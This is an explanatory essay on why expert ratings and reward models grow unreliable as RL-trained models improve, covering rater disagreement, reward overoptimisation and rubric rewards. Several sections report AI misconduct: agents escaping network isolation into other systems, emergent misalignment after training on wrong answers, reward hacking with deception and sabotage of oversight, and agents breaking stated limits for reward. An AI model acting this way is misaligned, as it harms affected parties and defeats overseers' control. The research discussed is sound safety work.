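Mathematics is probably further along. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business news report, describes Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who writes problems for the data company Surge AI. He writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, gives them to the latest ChatGPT, and gets the answer in half an hour. This is one man's experience in a field where answers are easy to check, but it is the situation Foody predicted for law.

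### How often experts agree

HealthBench, a medical test for AI models, offers the largest set of expert judgments. It contains 5,000 health conversations and was developed with help from 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Physicians also judged whether AI replies met written criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgments and found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people answering at random at that rate would split on about 35% of cases, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but by less than one might hope.

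As expected, physicians disagreed more about replies with less approval. They split on only 1.9% of cases when approval was nearly unanimous, but on 38.5% in the group with the least approval, where fewer than half of the verdicts were positive. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the same votes measure both the quality of the reply and the disagreement about it. When Borgohain and Mariathas left out each case's own votes, the pattern remained but explained only about 3% of the variation.

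Borgohain and Mariathas found much less evidence that specialised subjects cause disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 20.8% of family medicine cases and 25.0% of ophthalmology cases, and no two of the 26 specialties differed by a statistically significant amount. Physicians who judged cases in their own apparent specialty agreed no more than others did, although this was a weak test because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty. Family and internal medicine made up 41% of the questions, so HealthBench provides little information about rare tumours. On this evidence, closeness in quality matters more than specialisation.

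The same problem occurs outside AI. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' readings were 75.3% concordant overall but only 48% for atypia, the borderline category.

In *GDPval*, two professionals who graded the same piece of work agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when only one called a tie. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. This is the most direct evidence that judging gets harder as models improve. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) supports this only in part. Five people labelled each chatbot reply, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the replies. Their average kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.33. Agreement was highest on two simple baselines, as expected, but about the same for all the other models.

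Agreement also can't show whether the experts are right. Suppose every pair in *GDPval* were equally hard and nobody called a tie. Two graders who each independently pick the better work 82% of the time would then agree about 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²), close to the measured figure. But two graders who each pick the worse work 82% of the time would agree just as often. Agreement data can limit estimates of the noise in the grades, but they can't detect a bias the graders share, which more raters can't fix.

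### Peer review and the close calls

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested the consistency of its reviewing in 2014 and again in 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) analysed 882 papers from the second round. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of them. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half.

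The organisers then worked out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective. They used the decisions that reviewers had marked as marginal and the best papers, which received talks (orals and spotlights) instead of only posters. The last column is calculated from the acceptance rate.

| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Rejected by the other committee | Rejected if committees chose at random |
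|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| All except marginal acceptances | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Marginal rejections added | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The committees did 35% better than chance at the actual threshold, but only 8% better than chance at picking the very best papers. One committee chose 29 papers for talks and the other chose 25, with three in common. They also considered how broad an audience a paper would interest, so the choice of talks wasn't purely a judgment of quality. Still, the same committees judging the same papers were much less reliable at picking the best ones than at deciding which were good enough. Reinforcement learning on a strong policy requires something like picking the best, because most of the rollouts in a group are good enough.

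*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reanalysed the 2014 experiment. It split each reviewer's score into a part shared with other reviewers, a part reflecting the reviewer's general generosity, and a part specific to that reviewer's view of that paper. With general generosity removed, about half of the remaining variation was specific to the reviewer. The paper also compared scores with citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was not significant (0.05). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations, so the reviewers could recognise weak papers even though they couldn't rank the good ones.

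Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge that citations are a crude measure of a paper's worth. Accepted papers also have scores within a narrow band, which weakens any correlation between scores and citations. But scores used as a reward would have the same problem, because a policy whose answers are all decent also produces a narrow band.

Cortes and Lawrence also warn against treating consistency as the goal. Two committees that accepted papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong, because they would be judging the papers on style.

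### Disagreement that more experts would not cure

The physicians, professionals and reviewers in these studies disagreed even though they were all qualified. Their disagreement therefore isn't evidence of a shortage of qualified raters, and some of it would remain if experts were free and in unlimited supply.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the questions are written. In HealthBench, physicians had about two and a half times the odds of disagreeing when a question left out context or was ambiguously phrased. Surprisingly, genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Writing fuller questions is cheaper than finding better doctors, but it would remove only a little of the disagreement, since this factor too explained about 3% of the variation. Excluding unusual raters would do even less. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, disagreement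 fell by 0.06 percentage points.

Experts also want different things. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared stories by models that reason before writing with stories by models that don't. One annotator strongly favoured the reasoning models, and another preferred them only 37% of the time. Yet six of the seven had overall preferences that matched their own ratings of at least one quality fairly well. They noticed the same features but weighted them differently, with some caring more about clarity and others about emotional immediacy.

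The model above assumes there is one true quality difference for everyone to perceive, so it doesn't cover this case. Majority voting doesn't solve the problem, because it can erase real differences between annotators. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) cites earlier work in which this happened, and treats disagreement among experts as more than noise. Foody told Conversations with Tyler that he wants the poets who grade models to disagree "some amount", because too much consensus would miss unusual cases.

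In the same conversation, Cowen brought up studies in which readers often prefer AI-generated poems to human ones, although people with trained taste think them worse. Foody said it depends on what the developer is optimising for. Millions of people are qualified to judge a poem if the aim is to please ordinary users, but few are if the aim is to satisfy the top 1% of poetry experts. The number of qualified raters therefore depends partly on the developer's objective, and developers have a choice of objective with poetry that they don't have with drug doses.

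Where tastes differ this much, human agreement also limits what a reward model can learn. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared the sentences that models and readers pick out of a text. Newer models agreed with readers more than older ones did, but only up to the low level at which two readers agree with each other. Agreement between models kept rising, to more than four times that level.

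### Is the pool running out?

There is much less evidence on the supply of experts, and most of it comes from companies that sell experts' time. Foody made the strongest claim, telling Fast Company, as Dagens PS reports, that AI labs want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. *90% of human expertise is not verifiable*, from Pareto AI, another data vendor, claims that recruiting from ever bigger pools no longer works. It says an expert may need 30 to 40 hours to develop a single training task, and that the whole process can take four weeks. These figures may well be right, but both companies benefit if customers believe that good experts are hard to find.

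Meanwhile the number of expert raters is growing fast. Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Dagens PS puts Mercor's network at over 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists, though that figure may include people without current work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) quotes Foody as saying he plans to expand Mercor's workforce "by many orders of magnitude"; three orders of magnitude would take it from 30,000 people to 30 million.

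Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, and OpenAI chose fewer than 10% of those who applied to write tasks for *GDPval*. These low rates could mean that qualified people are rare, or that far more qualified people want the work than there are places. Bianet found people with doctorates who had applied and never got a contract.

Pay is just as hard to interpret as evidence of scarcity. PYMNTS, relaying Bloomberg, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $120 for software engineers. Mercor says it pays $111 an hour on average, against $31 for AI trainers in general. Specialists clearly cost more, but they do in other work too. One doctor told Fast Company that Mercor pays him about what he earns as a doctor, as one would expect if the company simply has to match his other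 job. Foody's explanation for paying poets $150 an hour is that a model can apply what one poet teaches it for billions of users, so the judgment is worth a lot however many poets there are. A rising price for the same kind of expert would be better evidence of scarcity, but the published rates are snapshots and vary widely. Mercor's own adverts offer lawyers $60 to $150 an hour.

High pay attracts raters, but some of the present supply may be temporary. Mint describes white-collar workers who turned to Mercor after applying for hundreds of jobs, when US unemployment had reached its highest level in four years. A dermatologist may spend evenings rating answers for $250 an hour, but training a new dermatologist takes years.

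A bigger workforce can also mean hastier work. A communications specialist told Bianet that her client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that exceeded the limit, while the number of people on the project tripled. This is one contractor's account, but in the model above, the changes she describes would add raters while raising the noise.

NeurIPS provides a more encouraging precedent. Its committees disagreed on 26% of papers in the first experiment, in 2014, and 23% in the second, in 2021, even though the number of reviewers grew from 1,474 to more than 8,000 and such rapid growth might have been expected to bring in weaker judges. Consistency did not collapse, though a modest decline could have gone unnoticed because the first experiment covered only 166 papers.

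The second step of the argument requires only that fewer experts qualify for each finer distinction, even if the total number of experts doesn't fall. None of these hiring figures measures how many qualify. A direct test would give raters with different amounts of training the same close comparisons, with answers known in advance, and count how many beat chance at each level of difficulty. Until someone runs this test, the shrinking pool is a plausible inference from how specialisation works.

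### Easier judging and help from AI

Another reply to the argument is that judging is easier than producing, so a modest number of experts can assess a lot of work. *GDPval* supports this in terms of time. Its tasks took professionals an average of 404 minutes to do and 109 minutes to assess, so an expert can assess nearly four pieces of work in the time it takes to produce one. At median wages, an assessment cost $86 and the work itself $361.

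This advantage shrinks when the answers are close in quality. If a single comparison needed 120 votes, as in the illustration, it would cost over $10,000, enough to pay professionals to do the task 28 times. A reward model doesn't need that many votes on each pair, but it does need votes that favor the better answer more often than not. Some errors aren't much easier to spot than to avoid. Noticing that a contract lacks a clause that only matters in one jurisdiction takes the same knowledge as including it.

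Experts can also use AI to find errors they would have missed, which in the model increases the quality difference they perceive. This help is valuable as long as the expert still does the judging. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software partly because, as a spokeswoman told Mint, some of them had used AI to write their critiques of AI. The company also uses AI models to spot tired or careless raters.

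AI has so far been a poor substitute for experts. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement between models to decide which items deserve an expert's time. In its preliminary study, AI models simulated a discussion between two experts who had labelled the same remarks differently. Even when the simulation started from the experts' own labels, it reached the answer they had agreed on in only about half of the cases, and giving the models the experts' personas didn't help. Answers from one model playing different experts were more alike than answers from different models playing the same expert, so telling a model to judge like a particular specialist apparently produces answers that reflect the model more than the specialist.

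OpenAI's automated grader for *GDPval* did better, agreeing with human graders 66% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. But the grader is based on GPT-5, and it agreed with people less often on the work of OpenAI's more capable models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output. If many raters rely on the same AI assistant, anything it overlooks or overrates biases all their judgments in the same direction. As with the influence of style, adding more raters makes this shared error more certain to appear in the combined result.

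## What happens when a model is trained hard on an imperfect reward

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring rollouts more likely, whether they scored high because they are good or because the scorer overrated them. The model therefore learns the scorer's mistakes along with real quality, and the mistakes make up a larger share of what it learns as the rollouts become more alike.

### How much of an apparent gain is real

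Suppose the proxy reward $r$ equals a rollout's true quality $q$ plus an error $e$, and that quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve (a normal distribution). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that the expected quality of a rollout with score $r$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = \mathbb{E}[q] + (r - \mathbb{E}[r])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

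Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The final fraction is the share of an apparent gain that is real.

If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the share is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%. If the policy then improves until its rollouts are all decent and their quality has a standard deviation of only 0.2, the share with the same scorer falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.25), or 14%. The table applies the formula to picking the highest-scoring of 16 rollouts, with the error's standard deviation fixed at 0.5.

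| Standard deviation of quality | Real share of the gain | Apparent gain | Real gain | Gain with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.97 | 1.58 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 14% | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

Between the last two rows, the apparent gain barely changes, but the real gain falls by about three quarters. Drift increases because the responses differ less in quality, even though the scorer is no worse. GRPO makes this hard to notice because it divides by the standard deviation, so the policy gets equally large updates whether quality accounts for 80% of the variation in scores or 14%.

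The example assumes that the errors stay the same size while the differences shrink. A reward model fitted to closer comparisons might make smaller errors, if the raters can judge those comparisons at all. Raters' random mistakes largely cancel out, but a reward model gives the same answer the same wrong score every time, so training keeps reinforcing the error.

Under these assumptions, more optimisation never does harm, because 14% of a gain is still an improvement. Over-optimisation, where the proxy reward keeps rising while quality falls, requires a different kind of error.

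### How quality can fall while the score rises

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of the ways this can happen, and answer length illustrates two of them. If longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. The policy can then raise its score by writing answers longer than any in the data, even though the extra length no longer helps. Length may also never have caused the quality, since informative answers tend to be long but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.

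A reward model inevitably has to score answers it wasn't trained on. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so even a small rewording usually produces a text that isn't in the reward model's training data.

A policy might also manipulate its scorer. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. That warning has become more relevant. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI agents looking for task solutions exploited weaknesses in their infrastructure, got around their network isolation and entered other organisations' systems.

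### The 2022 curves

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before quality falls. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs, then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

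"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tests two methods of optimisation, best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning with PPO. Best-of-$n$ generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy. For both methods, the paper measures distance from the starting policy as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the same divergence used in the RLHF penalty. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for the best of 16 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

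One of their riddles was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. Single questions are erratic, and the best of 30,000 answers, a pothole, had a higher gold score than the sponge. Averaged over many questions, the gold scores followed smooth curves:

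$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it later. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to $n$ = 60,000.

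The curve for reinforcement learning peaks where its slope, $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$, is zero. This happens at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the score is $\beta d$. This example uses $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, which are illustrative, not fitted. Scores are in standard deviations of the gold score, and the starting policy scores 0.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
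| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 (peak) | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

A developer who stops at a distance of 5 loses more than a quarter of the best possible gain, and one who continues to 10 gets a worse model than the original. The curve is fairly flat around the peak, so stopping slightly early sacrifices only a little of the gain. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, that is a distance of 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers.

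In the reinforcement learning experiments, larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example moves the peak from a distance of 2.72 to 4.48 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at about the same distance.

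These results come from GPT-3 models, and the gold model's labels were perfectly consistent, unlike those of human raters. The set-up also measures only the damage from copying the raters imperfectly, and leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what the designers want.

### What later tests changed

Some newer methods train the policy directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length didn't remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

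Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best achievable gain grows with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The intuition is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the best of $n$ draws from a bell curve is only about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations above the average. The formula fitted well when they tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and it still fitted when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

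If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, increasing $M$ from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 would raise it by 15%, and increasing $M$ to 100,000 would add another 12%. Such small gains are discouraging when specialists have to make the comparisons. However, $\ln M$ without the square root fitted nearly as well, and the experiment selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy. It also didn't use human preferences.

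In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, a task without a correct answer. Their gold model had learned from Reddit votes and agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time. Smaller models, trained on the gold model's verdicts, judged pairs of stories during policy training. Some gave only a verdict, and others reasoned first.

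The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of stories, but they usually trained worse policies. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked higher. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. One reasoning judge trained a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than after more training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test therefore isn't a reliable guide to how well it will work as a reward.

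Raychev and colleagues also observed the rise and fall directly. They rated the policies with Elo, the chess rating system, and the gold model decided each match. One policy trained with a reasoning judge climbed to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the gold model would prefer the peak version over the later one about 85% of the time. By then, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge had overtaken it, at 542. Unlike in 2022, larger policies peaked earlier with the reasoning judges, at around step 130 for 8 billion parameters and step 320 for 4 billion.

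A policy could get a high gold score even if its writing was repetitive. In one of the settings where the verdict-only judge did better, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. When a different model compared the best policies in two settings, it chose the ones trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. The verdict-only judges' advantage may therefore partly reflect bias in the gold model, which is also a verdict-only judge.

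### When a distance penalty gives no protection

RLHF penalises KL divergence to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this works depends on how common extreme errors are. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of personal wealth, a few huge values can dominate the average, whereas in a light-tailed one, such as the bell curve, very large values are too rare to matter much.

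Suppose the starting model writes a certain useless answer once in a million tries, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. A policy that writes this answer once in a hundred tries, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.08, because 99% of its behaviour is unchanged. If a rarer answer appears once in a trillion tries and is overrated by a million points, writing it once in 100,000 tries gives the same 10 points with a divergence of 0.00015. If the reward model's errors were instead bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1, gaining 10 points from them would require a divergence of at least 50.

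Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, yet are no better than it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty eventually leads to arbitrarily good policies. So the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked, and the errors must also have been of a kind that the penalty could control.

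Reward model scores seem to have been mostly light-tailed so far. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the scores of both looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for texts with extreme scores, they found only small rewards, on texts that the starting model would almost never write. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also notes that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed, so it had to create heavy-tailed scores artificially to test an alternative penalty, the Rényi divergence.

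The proof also doesn't show that training will find the bad policies, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both keep growing. A reward with an upper limit rules out this failure. GRPO also limits the influence of any single score, since no advantage can exceed 3.87 in a group of 16 rollouts. But the reassuring half of the result depends on error being independent of quality, which seems not to hold in practice.

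### What training on wrong answers does to the rest of the model

A flawed reward can also change how a model behaves outside the task it was trained on. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after being fine-tuned on insecure code. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning has the same effect. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini on code and on health, legal and car maintenance advice. One AI grader rewarded accurate answers and another rewarded inaccurate ones. The researchers then gave the models 44 unrelated prompts and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

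The models rewarded for wrong answers became increasingly misaligned during training. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. In their written reasoning, some models adopted a new character, such as a "bad boy persona". A reward is only a number and does not specify a character, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training draws on a representation of misaligned behaviour that the model already has.

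GPT-4o was fine-tuned on examples of bad advice, with 6,000 requests in each subject. After training on wrong car maintenance advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. This is worrying for specialised tasks, where raters miss subtle errors.

But these experiments are much more extreme than ordinary drift. Developers don't set out to reward wrong medical advice, and a proxy that has drifted still rewards many good answers. When training mixed correct and incorrect examples, misalignment depended on the share of incorrect ones. A more realistic test, with reward hacking on real coding tasks, found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. Training on just 200 harmless examples was also enough to remove the misalignment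 caused by insecure code.

### Verifiable rewards have side effects too

Training a model against a program that checks outcomes can also produce bad behaviour, even when every score is correct. Shen built tasks that an agent can complete within the stated rules, but it gets a higher reward by breaking them. In one, the agent completes computing jobs, partly by calling an external service. The instructions limit the number of calls, but nothing enforces the limit, and extra calls let the agent finish more work.

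Shen trained a model with 4 billion parameters on such tasks using GRPO. The model completed more real work but also broke the limit much more often. It learned to break rules even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded doing so. After 128 updates, in 97.9% of its attempts at the computing task, it broke a rule and earned more than any rule-abiding strategy could. In another task, the model had to repair software and publish evidence that the repair worked. Its score approached the maximum while it did less actual repair.

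Answer keys can also discourage a model from admitting ignorance. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than not answering. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared how often models attempted factual questions. A standard 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 unanswered, and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On questions both attempted, accuracy was about the same (17.4% and 17.1%).

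Reinforcement learning isn't the only kind of training that can lead a model to leave fewer questions unanswered. A version trained only to imitate another model's reasoning left 76 unanswered. DeepSeek-R1 also left far fewer unanswered than DeepSeek-V3 (81 against 480), but it was more accurate on the shared questions, and its confidence matched its accuracy better. Tu and colleagues conclude that verifiable rewards work, but developers often overstate the gains, for example by allowing the trained model more attempts than the model they compare it with.

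Answer keys and human ratings therefore each have an advantage. An answer key has almost no error, as the selection formula defines it, so it still works when rollouts are close in quality. But it doesn't measure anything outside the check. Human raters can notice a broken rule or an overconfident guess without a programmed test for it, though they judge less consistently.

### The standard defences

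The usual protection is the distance penalty. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, it slowed the policy down but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, so it worked like stopping training early. They cautioned that this result may depend on the training settings. Raychev and colleagues found that the weakest of their five penalties gave the highest gold score. Too strong a penalty stops training before the policy has learned what it could from the reward.

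Early stopping requires knowing when quality has peaked, but the proxy reward keeps rising after that point, so someone has to measure quality separately. This is much cheaper than using experts for the whole of training. If specialists assessed 100 answers from each of ten stages of a training run, at the 109 minutes and $86 per assessment that OpenAI measured in GDPval, the 1,000 assessments would take about 1,800 hours and cost $86,000. R1-Zero's training, by comparison, used 5.3 million scores. A hundred answers per stage would be enough to detect a large fall in quality, but not a small one. If the specialists overlook the same flaws as the reward model, they will miss the fall altogether.

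Developers can also average the scores of several reward models in an ensemble, which reduces errors that the models don't share. In the earlier example with a 14% real share, averaging four reward models with independent errors would raise the share to 39%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would rise only to 16%. Reward models fitted to the same ratings probably share many errors, because they learn the same raters' habits. Aouad and colleagues cite work which found, in the words of its title, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

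A fourth option is to collect new ratings of the current policy's answers and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated how much this should help, assuming that the constants stay the same and that distances add up. Dividing the total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final score. With the constants from the table and a total distance of 5, one stage gives 0.98, two give 2.71 and four give 4.44. Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same 1.73, so each additional reward model helps less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also stresses this limitation.

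Refreshing the reward model reduces errors on unfamiliar answers, because the new model has been trained on the kind of answers it must score. It doesn't help with the errors in the selection formula, which Gao and colleagues associate with $\alpha$. The new ratings may even contain more of these errors, since a better policy's answers are probably closer in quality and so harder to tell apart.

### Can patching keep up?

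Developers also fix individual hacks as they discover them, for instance by adding a test or a monitor. There is a serious argument that this can't work indefinitely. A policy that exploits a flaw has found behaviour that the reward favours, and a patch makes one such behaviour less rewarding but leaves the others in place. Longer tasks and more tools give the policy more possible behaviours, and more computing power lets it explore more of them, while developers can find and fix flaws only about as fast as people can work.

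Replacing the people doing the patching with a learned monitor doesn't fully solve this. The policy can generate as many attempts as the computing budget allows and learn from the score of each one. But the monitor learns what the designers want from a limited number of human judgments, and it has the fewest for new and ambiguous cases.

A defence arguably only has to make hacking harder than doing the task properly, so it needn't anticipate every hack. One general rule can cover many hacks that nobody has listed. Shen provides some evidence for this. He subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the record of an attempt contained any violation. In theory, following the rules becomes the best strategy once the penalty exceeds what breaking them can gain. If a rule-breaking attempt could earn 0.9 and the best rule-abiding one 0.6, any penalty above 0.3 would be enough.

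Training with this penalty also reduced violations on different tasks. Shen used it to train a model on resource limits, then tested the model on 32 unfamiliar tasks in which the rules about evidence changed partway through. The model finished 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for a model trained on the task reward alone, and both models completed all the actual work. When the penalty was introduced only after a model had learned to break rules, it reduced the rule-breaking but didn't eliminate it.

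This makes the pessimistic argument less urgent but doesn't refute it. Shen's penalty worked because the environment recorded every violation and the model couldn't alter the record. Many real hacks, such as editing a test or entering a system without permission, are similarly easy to recognise, and developers can penalise them as a class. But no such record shows whether a research plan overlooks a problem that only a specialist would notice. Penalising that would require another judge, which would also make errors that the policy could find.

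## Rubrics and AI judges in place of human ratings

An AI judge is a language model that scores another model's output. It can score every rollout in a training run, which would take human experts far too long. If a developer asks only for an overall score, the score depends on whatever criteria the judge happens to apply. Developers therefore often supply a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a single task. The judge assesses whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted average of these verdicts.

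### A rubric worked by hand

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the reward for an answer as

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. An answer key is the simplest case, with a single criterion that a program can check.

One of their training questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the full dose is 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the recommended starting dose is about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table lists shortened versions of the criteria for this question, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training. The two answers are invented.

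| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dosing formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Doesn't overlook the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only partially | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Writes out the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Works the patient's blood values into the explanation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
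| Explains what the base deficit indicates | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 5.3 / 5.3 = 1.00 | 3.6 / 5.3 = 0.68 |

Bicarbonate moves potassium out of the blood and into the cells, which can disturb the heart's rhythm if the patient's potassium is already low. Suppose answer B includes a warning to check potassium first and answer A doesn't. None of the seven criteria covers potassium, so B gets no credit for the warning, and it loses 0.32 for leaving out details a doctor could do without. GRPO would make answers like A more likely. Adding a false statement to A wouldn't lower its score unless the statement conflicted with one of the criteria.

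### How much rubrics add

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, collected about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, both working from reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. The policy, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

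They combined the verdicts in two ways. The explicit method is the weighted average above. In the implicit method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one mark from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose numerical weights. They compared both methods with three simpler rewards: a mark out of ten with no rubric, a mark out of ten for how the answer compares with the reference answer, and a reward based on a fixed list of generic criteria such as conciseness.

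The implicit method did best overall. Its scores were higher than those from marking without a rubric, by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, the medical test with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The generic criteria did worse because they missed what each question required. The implicit method had a small but consistent advantage over marking against a reference answer.

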